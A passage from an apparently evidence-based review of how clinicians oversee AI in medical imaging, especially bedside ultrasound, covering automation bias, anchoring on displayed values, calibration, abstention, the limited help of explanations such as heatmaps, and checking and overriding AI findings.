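Newer evidence casts doubt on the example's assumption that committing first makes people harder to sway. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

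Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help. In the last block, participants who did this finished with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last three blocks, final answers were also less accurate than the unaided first answers, so participants were giving up correct judgements they had already recorded. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not changed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had got worse.

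The last block is hard to interpret because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and because software that is always wrong is an extreme case. The experiment is still relevant to bedside use because a quick yes/no judgement about a heart is closer to a focused scan than reading a mammogram is. It suggests that recording a first answer protects clinicians only if they look again when the software disagrees.

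Evidence from written cases is also mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a language model either before or after working through a case themselves. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The first group did about 9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone scored 87%, so this was another test in which deferring to it helped. The researchers also saw signs that the model's supposedly independent analysis was following the doctor's answers, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

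Concurrent reading is the better choice for a novice using software that has outperformed similar users on similar patients, especially if delay is dangerous. Sequential reading is better when the clinician is experienced, the patient is unlike those in the validation study, or a risky treatment depends on two sources agreeing. In the pathology experiment described earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure seemed to make the errors from automation bias larger, so clinicians may most need to form a separate judgement when they are short of time.

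By the time the clip is saved, the person holding the probe has usually been watching the heart for a minute or so. They can take a few seconds to say "normal", "reduced" or "very poor" aloud before tapping the button to run the software. This isn't possible if the software labels the live picture, as the lung tool tested in Vietnam did, unless the user can switch the labels off.

### What it costs to make people commit first

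A cognitive forcing function is a design step that makes users think before accepting an answer. It may require them to give their own answer first, as in the heart-sound experiment, or simply make them pause. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, cite earlier research in which requiring a first judgement reduced overreliance. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and also notes alert fatigue among physicians. Clinicians soon click through a prompt that appears on every scan without thinking, so it makes more sense to reserve it for results near a treatment threshold or outputs that would trigger an invasive procedure.

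In the language-model trial, cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors worked first and 631 when the model did, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. That delay would be tolerable for a long written case but not during a resuscitation, where a one-word estimate is more realistic than a form.

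Clinicians may also dislike having to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's finding. Schaffernak and colleagues note that they may see this as a threat to their autonomy, or hesitate to tell a patient that the AI disagreed with them. The public seems to prefer that doctors judge first. In an online experiment, 570 people in Germany imagined visits to an eye doctor, who used AI to suggest a diagnosis in two of the five versions. Trust in the decision averaged 5.35 out of 7 among people who read the version where the doctor judged first, and 4.87 among those who read the other AI version. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. The participants were mostly young and were not patients, so the result is weak evidence of how a frightened person in an emergency department would respond.

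Penn State describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. They were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, than one who had read it both before and after. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, the researchers acknowledge that reading twice may take longer and that its protection against anchoring is theoretical.

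### An "objective anchor"

A displayed number can anchor a clinician's estimate even when the number is wrong. When Clarius announced its ejection-fraction tool in June 2026, its vice president of marketing called it "an objective anchor for clinicians", by which she presumably meant a firm reference point.

"Objective" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the software gives the same answer whenever it measures the same heart, or that the answer is correct. There is little evidence even for the first claim. *Reproducibility of echocardiographic measurements of left ventricular systolic function*, a meta-analysis, found only one study that had reported the reliability of AI ejection fractions. That study's score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, was better than the figures for human readers, but a high reliability score does not show that the measurements are correct.

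A large trial in a hospital echocardiography laboratory shows how strongly a displayed measurement can influence experts. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) gave ten cardiologists 3,495 stored heart scans with an ejection fraction and its tracing already in the reporting software. AI had produced half of the measurements and sonographers the rest, and the cardiologists mostly could not tell which. They could change the value by redrawing the tracing.

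When cardiologists saw an AI measurement, their final value differed from it by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and from the value another cardiologist had given the same scan in an earlier report by 6.3 points. When they saw a sonographer's measurement, the two gaps were 3.8 and 7.2 points. He and colleagues interpret this pattern as an anchoring effect. The final values may have been close to the initial measurements partly because those measurements were good, but the pull toward them was present whether a person or a program had supplied the number.

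Anchoring on the AI's first value seems to have helped, since the final values in that group were closer to the earlier reports. But the trial's main measure was how often cardiologists changed the first value by more than 5 points (17% of scans with AI and 27% with sonographers). A low rate can mean that the first values were accurate or that the cardiologists were reluctant to change them. A less experienced reader at the bedside would probably find it harder to correct a wrong value.

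Readers sometimes resist an AI's first reading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a mammography study, the odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when that reading came from AI as when it came from a radiologist. The study had only four second readers, and unadjusted final accuracy was still lower when AI read first.

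### Percentage, range, category or outline

An ejection fraction shown as a bare percentage, such as "42%", looks more precise than it is. In *Empowering Medical Students*, software measured ejection fractions on clips that students had recorded with handheld scanners, and its limits of agreement with cardiologists' visual estimates were −14.4 to +11.5 percentage points. *Single-Site Experience with an Automated Artificial Intelligence Application* reports limits of −8.7 to +17.6 points between another program and cardiologists. Both intervals span about 26 points.

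Displaying a range lets the physician see the uncertainty. An interval of that width centred on 42% would appear as "29% to 55%", making it immediately clear that the heart may or may not be weak. The screen should also show how often the true value falls inside the range. AutoEF, the program that displays a margin such as ±6%, had a typical error of about 7 points in its FDA test. If the errors followed a bell curve and every patient had a ±6-point margin, that margin would contain the expert's value only about 60% of the time, while many users would probably assume a figure closer to 95%.

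How the software calculates the range also matters. *Single-Site Experience* gives some support for basing it on image quality, as AutoEF does, since the average gap between software and cardiologists narrowed as image quality improved. But the gap also widened as heart function improved, and a range based only on image quality would not account for that.

A category such as "mildly reduced" fits the question a bedside clinician is asking and avoids false precision. Software can also assign categories well. In *Empowering Medical Students*, software that placed each heart above or below 50% agreed with a formal echocardiogram about as well as cardiologists who viewed the students' clips, and much better than the students did. But a category, like the 40% cut-off discussed earlier, hides how close the patient is to the boundary. It can also anchor a reader, as a number can. The wrong suggestions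 that misled radiologists in the mammography experiment were categories.

Showing a value with its tracing gives the clinician something specific to correct. The cardiologists in He's trial made at least a small change in 63% of the scans with an AI measurement, which they could do by moving a line. Checking takes time, though. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, both radiologists took longer on average with an AI overlay than without it. An outline around a ventricle is easier to check than a heatmap, which colours the areas that influenced a classification and has no anatomical edge to follow.

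None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to different displays of the same ejection fraction, so there is no direct evidence about which display prevents the most errors. The best-supported choice is to show the value with its tracing and a range that reflects the measurement's actual error. The tracing can help the clinician spot a bad measurement, and the range helps keep them from relying too heavily on a good one. If the device shows only "42%", the clinician can get the range from the product's validation study.

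A separate choice is whether to enter the number in the record by default. Clarius says its tool "calculates and documents" the percentage without user intervention. The cardiologists in He's study also started with a filled-in value, but their job was to review it. A busy emergency physician may never open that field. A safer default is to save the value as a draft that expires unless the clinician confirms it. Where the product doesn't allow this, clinicians should write their own visual estimate beside the number, or delete the number if the view was poor.

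### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. If the software reports an 80% chance of a weak heart on each of 100 patients' scans, about 80 of those patients should have one. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. In a clinic where 6% of patients have weak hearts, a program that reported 6% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated, but clinicians couldn't use it to distinguish patients who have weak hearts from those who don't.

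Calibration can also fail when the software moves to a new setting. Suppose a company calibrates its program on patients half of whom have weak hearts. An 80% score then means the scan has multiplied the odds of a weak heart by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have weak hearts, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 17%, but the program will still show 80%. If the company has instead calibrated the program for that clinic, the 80% already accounts for the low prevalence, and a clinician who lowers it because the condition is rare will count the prevalence twice. Clinicians therefore need to know which patients the program was calibrated on to interpret the score.

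Many AI scores look like probabilities but are not. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports an experiment in which clinicians saw scores from 0 to 100 for three possible causes of breathlessness. The researchers had adjusted the scale so that 50 was the cut-off for every disease. The Koios breast score changed from "probably benign" to "suspicious" at 0.5. A patient just above either cut-off doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of disease. Unless the manufacturer says that a score is a calibrated probability for a named population, clinicians can safely use it only to tell a borderline output from a clear one.

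### When the software declines to answer

Abstention means the software gives no finding because the input is unsuitable or its answer is too uncertain. Abstaining can make the remaining answers much more reliable. Suppose a program is right on 85 of 100 scans and abstains on 20, half of which it would have got wrong. It is then right on 75 of the other 80, or 94%. The clinician has to read the 20 difficult scans without the program's help, and the higher accuracy figure doesn't apply to them.

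When the software withholds a finding, developers usually assume that clinicians will read the scan as if the software did not exist. *Selective Prediction* tested this assumption by having 259 hospital clinicians decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in written cases of acute breathlessness. All of them first worked without AI. Some then saw all of its outputs, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong outputs and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the output was wrong or hidden, and the comparable decisions without AI.

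| | No AI | Outputs shown | Outputs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong outputs stopped them from prompting unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than without AI. They had all ticked a box acknowledging that a hidden output could be positive or negative. Many apparently still took a missing score as a hint that the disease was absent, or focused on the diagnoses with visible scores. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

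The experiment favored abstention because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which answers to hide. Real software has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, so it will hide more correct answers and show more wrong ones.

When the software returns no result, the clinician's estimate of the probability of disease should stay the same or perhaps rise, because very sick patients are often hard to scan. In the Glasgow study, the software returned no ejection fraction for about four in ten handheld scans. "Heart function not assessed: judge by eye or repeat the view" might work better than "defers to you" because it states what still needs to be done, though nobody in this experiment tested that wording.

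### "Not Suspected" is not a normal scan

A negative output from Sonio Suspect, the fetal program that helped physicians find many more abnormalities, covers only a limited set of findings. Morisset and colleagues report that the program labels each finding "Suspected", "Not Suspected" or "Can't be Analyzed". In the first three months of pregnancy, it can assess only four of its eight findings.

On a view of the heart's four chambers, the program checks whether both ventricles are present and balanced, and whether the organs in the chest are on the correct sides. It does not check for a hole in the wall between the ventricles, so it could answer "Not Suspected" to both questions on an image that shows one. It also does not check for spina bifida, cleft lip or kidney disease. The physicians in the study could report other abnormalities, but the comparison counted only the eight on the program's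 list, so its accuracy figures do not cover the rest.

A scan with no flags may barely lower the overall risk of a serious abnormality, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 fetuses have a serious abnormality, and that 50 of those abnormalities are on the program's list. The program catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags a tenth of all the other fetuses. Among the 8,960 fetuses with no flag, 140 still have a serious abnormality, so the risk has fallen only from 2% to about 1.6%. The negative likelihood ratio is 0.11 for a listed finding, which is nearly strong evidence of absence, but 0.78 for any serious abnormality, which is almost no evidence.

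The program can return "Can't be Analyzed" only for the two findings about organs on the wrong side of the body, when it lacks the fetus's position or a necessary landmark. For the other six, it always chooses between "Suspected" and "Not Suspected". This is awkward for a finding such as a missing corpus callosum, because the structure can be absent from the image if the fetus lacks it or if the slice missed it. The program also checks for the corpus callosum only after the user identifies the lengthwise view of the brain by hand, so the lack of a warning may only mean that the program never checked.

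Before relying on a negative output, a clinician should be able to complete the sentence "The software checked for ___ on ___ and did not detect it." For the breathless man, that might be "The software checked for B-lines in the two lung zones I scanned and did not detect them." The chart should use those words instead of "lungs normal", so that the next doctor knows that six zones remain unscanned and that the software did not check for fluid around the lung.

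## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Knowing what the software checked for doesn't tell the clinician why it gave a particular answer. Developers often try to show why with an explanation, which is anything the software displays to justify an output. It might be a patch of colour over part of the image, a stored scan that resembles the patient's, or a named feature such as "indistinct margin".

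The outline around a ventricle is part of the measurement and the clinician can check it directly, so it is not an explanation in this sense. A patch of colour over the same ventricle, next to the words "reduced function", can't be checked this way, because the patch can be in the right place while the answer is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification whatever the explanation. Some displays, such as a box around a suspected lump, fall in between. The box doesn't prove anything, but it shows readers where to look so they can judge the lump for themselves.

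### Heatmaps, stored examples and named features

A common method of making a heatmap calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. The heatmap can reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of the image, such as the shadow of a rib. But Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that a heatmap shows only which areas the network was sensitive to, not what it found there. The colour may lie over the left ventricle whether or not the network has judged the contraction correctly. Ultrasound adds another difficulty because the image moves. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* warns that a heatmap may look anatomically plausible on one stored frame but change on the frames next to it.

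Software can also justify an answer by showing similar images from its training data. Nicolson and colleagues built a network of this kind that estimates gestational age from a picture of the fetal head. It compares the picture with small parts of training images, then scores each age band, most of them about two weeks wide:

score for an age band = Σ (similarity to each example × that example's weight for the band).

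The clinician sees the matching parts side by side and can notice, for instance, that an example shows a different slice of the head. The display doesn't show how the two parts are alike, and it leaves out part of the calculation. The network had 65 stored examples, too many to show, so the researchers removed the weaker links until four examples represented 80% of the calculation on average.

Named features are closer to the way clinicians describe images. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines the image with radiologists' standard terms for a breast lump. In one cancer, removing the word "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of malignancy by 74 percentage points. A clinician can check whether that word fits by looking at the edge of the lump. However,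 "indistinct" also carried a large weight in a benign lump that the model classified correctly, so agreeing with the word isn't enough to diagnose cancer. Radiologists annotated the features in this study, so the weights show how much each word affected the prediction, not whether the software could recognise the feature by itself.

### What has to go right for an explanation to catch an error

Supporters argue that explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* recommends showing a coloured overlay and a one-sentence reason at the point of care, so that clinicians can check a recommendation and detect hidden errors. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues that specialists who can see a model's internal logic can notice when it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanied the disease in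 the training data but has no medical connection with it.

An explanation helps a clinician catch an AI error only if it reflects what the model used and the clinician understands it, recognises that something is wrong with it and changes the decision as a result. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time when the previous ones had, explanations would help clinicians catch only about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

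Explanations don't always reflect how a model works. Nicolson and colleagues cite research showing that many methods produce heatmaps that do not depend on the model. A clinician who examines such a heatmap learns nothing about the output. The paper also cites work in which explanations failed to reveal shortcuts the model was using.

Recognising a bad explanation is also difficult because a correct answer can come with a strange heatmap. When Zhong and colleagues removed the descriptive terms from their model, its heatmaps tended to spread to irrelevant structures even where the prediction was correct. Suppose software is wrong on 15 of 100 scans, and its heatmap looks odd on 6 of those 15 and on 13 of the 85 it got right. An odd heatmap then multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.6, but a clinician who rejected all 19 outputs with odd heatmaps would discard 13 correct answers to catch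 6 errors. Recording a new clip makes more sense. A normal-looking heatmap is even less informative, since 9 of the other 81 outputs are wrong, which lowers the risk of error only from 15% to 11%.

### Dating a pregnancy with and without an explanation

Nicolson and colleagues used their network to test the effects of a prediction and its explanation separately. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated gestational age from 65 stored images of fetal heads, spread fairly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks. They first did this without the network's help. At least a day later, they repeated the task with the network's estimate, shown as a range such as 18–20 weeks. After another day or more, they did so with the estimate plus the matching example images and heatmaps.

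| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the network's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The network's estimate cut the average error by a third. Adding the explanation cut it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance. The changes the paper lists for its ten clinicians are compatible with an average effect of the explanation anywhere from about a 4.5-day decrease in error to a 1.7-day increase.

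The network alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates. Explanations did not significantly change how far they moved towards those estimates or how often they relied on the network appropriately. Even with explanations, they ignored a more accurate estimate from the network about twice as often as they followed one that was less accurate than their own.

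With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate, a difference the averages hide. One clinician, whose error fell by 7.1 days, said that seeing which area the model used had improved their trust and understanding. Their agreement with the network rose from 49% to 98%. Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The researchers found nothing in the clinicians' age, experience or earlier opinions of AI that predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had usually improved, but the one whose error rose most, by 4.6 days, had also found it interesting to see how the AI reached its answer.

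The comments suggest that clinicians often had trouble understanding the explanations. One couldn't see why some of the examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy. Another noticed that the software had highlighted part of the skull where artefacts make the image unreadable to the naked eye, but added that "maybe the algorithm can" analyse it. This clinician had spotted an odd explanation but had no way to tell whether the network had found a real pattern or made a mistake.

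The clinicians' confidence rose slightly at each stage, although they may simply have felt surer the third time they did the task. Their trust did not change significantly, and their willingness to use such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study.

Ten readers are too few to show whether explanations help on average, and all of them saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the small improvement. The sonographers also had little basis for challenging the network, because they normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus and don't train to do it by eye. A user of the Butterfly pregnancy tool, which gives a gestational age without a fetal measurement, would be in a similar position. A sonographer who also had a head measurement could check the estimate against it and might not need the explanation. The main results average over all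 65 images, so they don't show whether explanations helped on the images the network got badly wrong.

### A biased model that displayed its bias

A larger experiment tested that kind of failure with chest X-rays rather than ultrasound. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Each clinician worked on two cases without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

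Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. Heatmaps therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, with an uncertainty range from nearly 3 points of further harm to about 7 points of benefit. The study can't rule out a useful effect, but heatmaps probably didn't restore most of the lost accuracy.

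The heatmaps seem to have shown the age-biased model's fault, since they highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. These clinicians might have thought the colours unimportant, or noticed them and trusted the score anyway, and the accuracy figures don't show which. Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to see a pattern. An auditor who found the bones highlighted in most of 300 heatmaps would have much better evidence of a fault.

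*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), a later experiment with physicians that also used X-rays, found something similar. About half of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. A box around the abnormality with a written report did best, but 32% of the diagnoses made with it were still false and another 20% were partly false. Each physician saw only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each type of explanation, so the ranking may partly reflect which cases they saw.

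Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of 41 doctors and pharmacists who assessed chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify incorrect ones. In related interviews, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, while others looked to them for confirmation of what they already believed. A physician who expects a weak heart could likewise take a heatmap over the ventricle as confirmation.

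### What ten radiologists wanted, and what changed their minds

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) compared three types of explanation, also outside ultrasound. Ten radiologists from eight British institutions, with an average of almost 15 years' experience, staged lung cancers on PET-CT. For each case, they first chose a stage alone, then could revise it after seeing an AI recommendation and again after seeing an explanation.

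Each participant saw a heatmap on one case, a plot of the features behind the classification on another, and a decision tree showing the logic step by step on a third. A consultant radiologist helped prepare mock recommendations and explanations from real reports, so the study did not depend on whether an explanation accurately reflected a working model. The researchers altered one recommendation for each participant to create a disagreement.

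The radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt software with any of the three explanations than software without one. They also rated all three as useful, but the statistical test compared their ratings with 1, the lowest score on a five-point scale. A positive result is therefore weak evidence that they found the explanations useful. Six radiologists ranked the heatmap first, mainly because it was simple and fitted their usual way of looking for lesions.

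Although the radiologists liked the explanations, only one of about 30 staging decisions changed after an explanation. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had too little time with the system to develop trust, or that the recommended stage alone often showed which lesions the software had counted. The radiologists were also experts who had already settled on an answer and had a chance to revise it, which left little for the explanation to correct. Novices might respond differently.

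Developers who choose explanations by their popularity with clinicians may also drop some that expose errors. In the interviews, some feature plots revealed faulty logic, such as a classification that depended too simply on distance from the main tumour, but participants often blamed the explanation instead of concluding that the AI was wrong. The decision tree took more effort to read, but it helped the radiologists find subtler classification errors because they could compare its steps with their own reasoning. This comparison is possible because cancer staging follows written rules, but there is no equivalent set of steps for deciding from a moving picture that a heart looks weak.

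### When explanations have improved accuracy

The overall evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review covering many kinds of medical AI, counted 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. This count gives small studies as much weight as large ones, and a study with ten readers can easily miss a real benefit.

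One of the more convincing positive results comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The gain is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. As in the pregnancy study, responses varied. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

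Explanations may also help non-specialists more than specialists. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which internal and emergency medicine physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came with marks on the image, but radiologists showed no clear improvement. Bedside ultrasound users have more in common with the emergency physicians, and a mark that points to an abnormality gives them something to examine. A benefit is plausible when the advice is right, but this finding doesn't show that marks help anyone reject wrong advice.

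*Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening* tested a chart derived from a network's internal representation of the scan. With the chart, residents' average AUC rose from 0.616 to 0.748, and experts' rose from 0.966 to 0.975. The study compared reading with the chart to reading without it, so the residents may have benefited from the AI's information rather than from insight into how it worked.

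Displaying more information can also have drawbacks. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians review stored breast ultrasound images with progressively more detailed AI output. Stress was about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale when the software displayed probabilities and the suspected tumour's location than when it gave only a diagnosis. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed. The clinicians were also sitting at a computer, whereas someone steering a probe has less attention to spare for the display.

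In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, example images and named concepts improved both clinicians' opinions and objective results. Heatmaps and similar displays more often improved opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile. The pregnancy experiment shows that an example-based explanation can also confuse people.

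### Explanation or validation

Many people in the field regard explanations as a condition of trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Ultrasound* lists explainable outputs, a good fit with existing workflows and user involvement in development among the features that would improve adoption at the bedside. Wong (2025) reports clinicians' concern that some models are a "black box" whose workings nobody can inspect, and that this may undermine trust. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, and Nicolson and colleagues read it as favouring explainable AI.

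However, Nicolson and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that rigorously testing the model, including on outside data, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. One sonographer in the pregnancy study took the same view, saying that proof of accuracy was all the explanation they needed to use the algorithm confidently.

Validation measures average performance. If software has a sensitivity of 90%, a physician knows that it misses one weak heart in ten, but not whether it has missed this patient's. A clinician with an unusual patient has good reason to want help with that individual case, which an explanation is supposed to provide. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, found tentative evidence that explanations might help. When the AI was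 wrong, clinicians' confidence fell by 0.154 points with explanations and 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations. Both results favour explanations, but the uncertainty was large.

Validation can also find some errors. The biased pneumonia model would fail an ordinary test if the developer reported results by age, because it would wrongly flag most patients over 80 who didn't have pneumonia. A department could see this in a table, and wouldn't have to rely on a physician noticing highlighted bones in a heatmap during a busy shift. Heatmaps can still be useful earlier, when developers review many of them together to look for shortcuts.

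For a bedside clinician, the software's accuracy in similar patients is currently a much better reason to rely on a finding than a convincing explanation. Manufacturers often don't publish this accuracy data, and an appealing overlay may make its absence less noticeable. A department choosing between two devices should ask each manufacturer for error rates by age, body size, scanner and type of user before it considers the heatmaps. If neither can supply them, the department can compare the software's findings with formal scans of its own patients.

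## Checking and overriding the machine

Manufacturers and regulators usually count on a clinician to catch wrong outputs by reviewing each finding before anyone acts on it. The clinician can then override the finding by rejecting or editing it and acting on another judgement. Review protects patients only if the clinician can see what the finding is based on, knows enough to judge it, has time to do so and can reject it without much trouble. The clinician must also be right often enough when they disagree with the software, or their overrides will replace correct findings with wrong ones.

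Findings such as a traced ejection fraction, a B-line count, a suspected leg clot and a pregnancy dated by software differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

### A traced ejection fraction

When an ejection fraction is calculated from a tracing, the clinician can check the tracing and often redraw it. In an editorial quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *Research at ASE 2025* (2025), Poterucha and colleagues suggest that measurements people can verify may help with automation bias.

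A tracing of the ventricle helps only a clinician who can identify the ventricle's wall in the image. Strands of muscle inside the ventricle can look like its edge, so a beginner may approve a tracing that follows them. *Practical guidance for echocardiography for cancer therapy-related cardiac dysfunction* (2026) recommends comparing measurements with a highly experienced examiner's visual assessment, and checking that any change since an earlier scan is visible in the images. An emergency physician working alone at night has no such examiner, but can often find the earlier scan for comparison.

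In the 2023 blinded trial by He and colleagues, cardiologists sat at a workstation with no patient to look after, which is a much better setting than a clinician has at the bedside. Even so, they spent a median of 54 seconds on each AI measurement and 64 seconds on each sonographer's.

The cardiologists changed 17% of the AI values and 27% of the sonographers' values by more than 5 percentage points, but the 17% is not the AI's error rate. In half of the AI group's scans, the cardiologists' final value differed by more than 5 points from another cardiologist's earlier reading. If experts reading separately differ that often, a reviewer who measured every heart from scratch would probably have disagreed with far more than 17% of the AI values.

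Few of the edits would have affected treatment. An ejection fraction of 35% is a threshold for considering an implantable defibrillator. The cardiologists moved the AI's value across it in 22 of 1,740 scans, and the sonographers' value in 54 of 1,755. They changed the AI measurements by an average of 4.2 points on poor images and 2.0 on good ones. On poor images, the AI measurements needed about as much correction as the sonographers' did, so the trial gives less reason to trust the AI on the poor images that bedside clinicians often get.

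*Artificial Intelligence-based Automated Echocardiographic Analysis and the Workflow of Sonographers* (Sakamoto, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports how often sonographers changed automated measurements during everyday hospital examinations. Four sonographers in Tokyo scanned 585 patients and had automated measurements on randomly chosen days. The software drew its tracings on the images, and the sonographers measured again by hand where they thought it was wrong. For nearly every type of measurement, more than 90% of the automated values reached the final report without significant change. The rate was lower for the internal diameter of the left ventricle, at 87% when the ventricle was full and 71% when it was contracted.

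On days with AI, the average examination included 85 measurements instead of 25 but took 13.0 minutes instead of 14.3. Checking 85 measurements for five seconds each would take about seven minutes, more than half the examination. The sonographers probably checked some values carefully and glanced at the rest, so a low edit rate doesn't show that someone checked every number. Most of the patients also had normal hearts, so a careless check was less likely to matter.

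Some edits also achieve nothing. The review *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow* describes a test on 602 scans in which automated measurements differed less from those of each of three human readers than the readers' measurements differed from one another. A physician who changes 52% to 49% may be replacing one reasonable value with another. An edit is worth the time if the tracing is visibly wrong or the new value would change the patient's care.

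### B-lines and a leg vein

Suppose the software counts four B-lines in one zone of the breathless man's lung and the physician sees two. Many clinicians treat three or more in a zone as abnormal, so only the software's count would make this zone abnormal. If the software marks the lines it counted, the physician can check whether all four start at the pleura and run down the image. If it shows only "4", the physician has to count again on a moving image. B-lines shift as the lung slides, and neighbouring ones merge, so the physician and the software may both have counted correctly at different points in the breath.

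Clinicians can settle many of these disagreements with the software by holding the probe still for another breath or two, but this won't make up for a lack of skill. In the Vietnamese intensive-care study, non-experts working without the software recognised merged B-lines only 6% of the time. Users like them would usually be wrong to overrule the software when it reports merged lines, but they can still reject a B-line count from an image that doesn't show the pleura.

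A clinician scanning a leg vein performs the test as well as reading it, so they know how hard they pressed and whether the leg hurts at that spot. If the software reports a clot and the clinician suspects a false alarm, they can place the probe squarely over the vein and press again. A vein that now flattens completely probably has no clot at that point.

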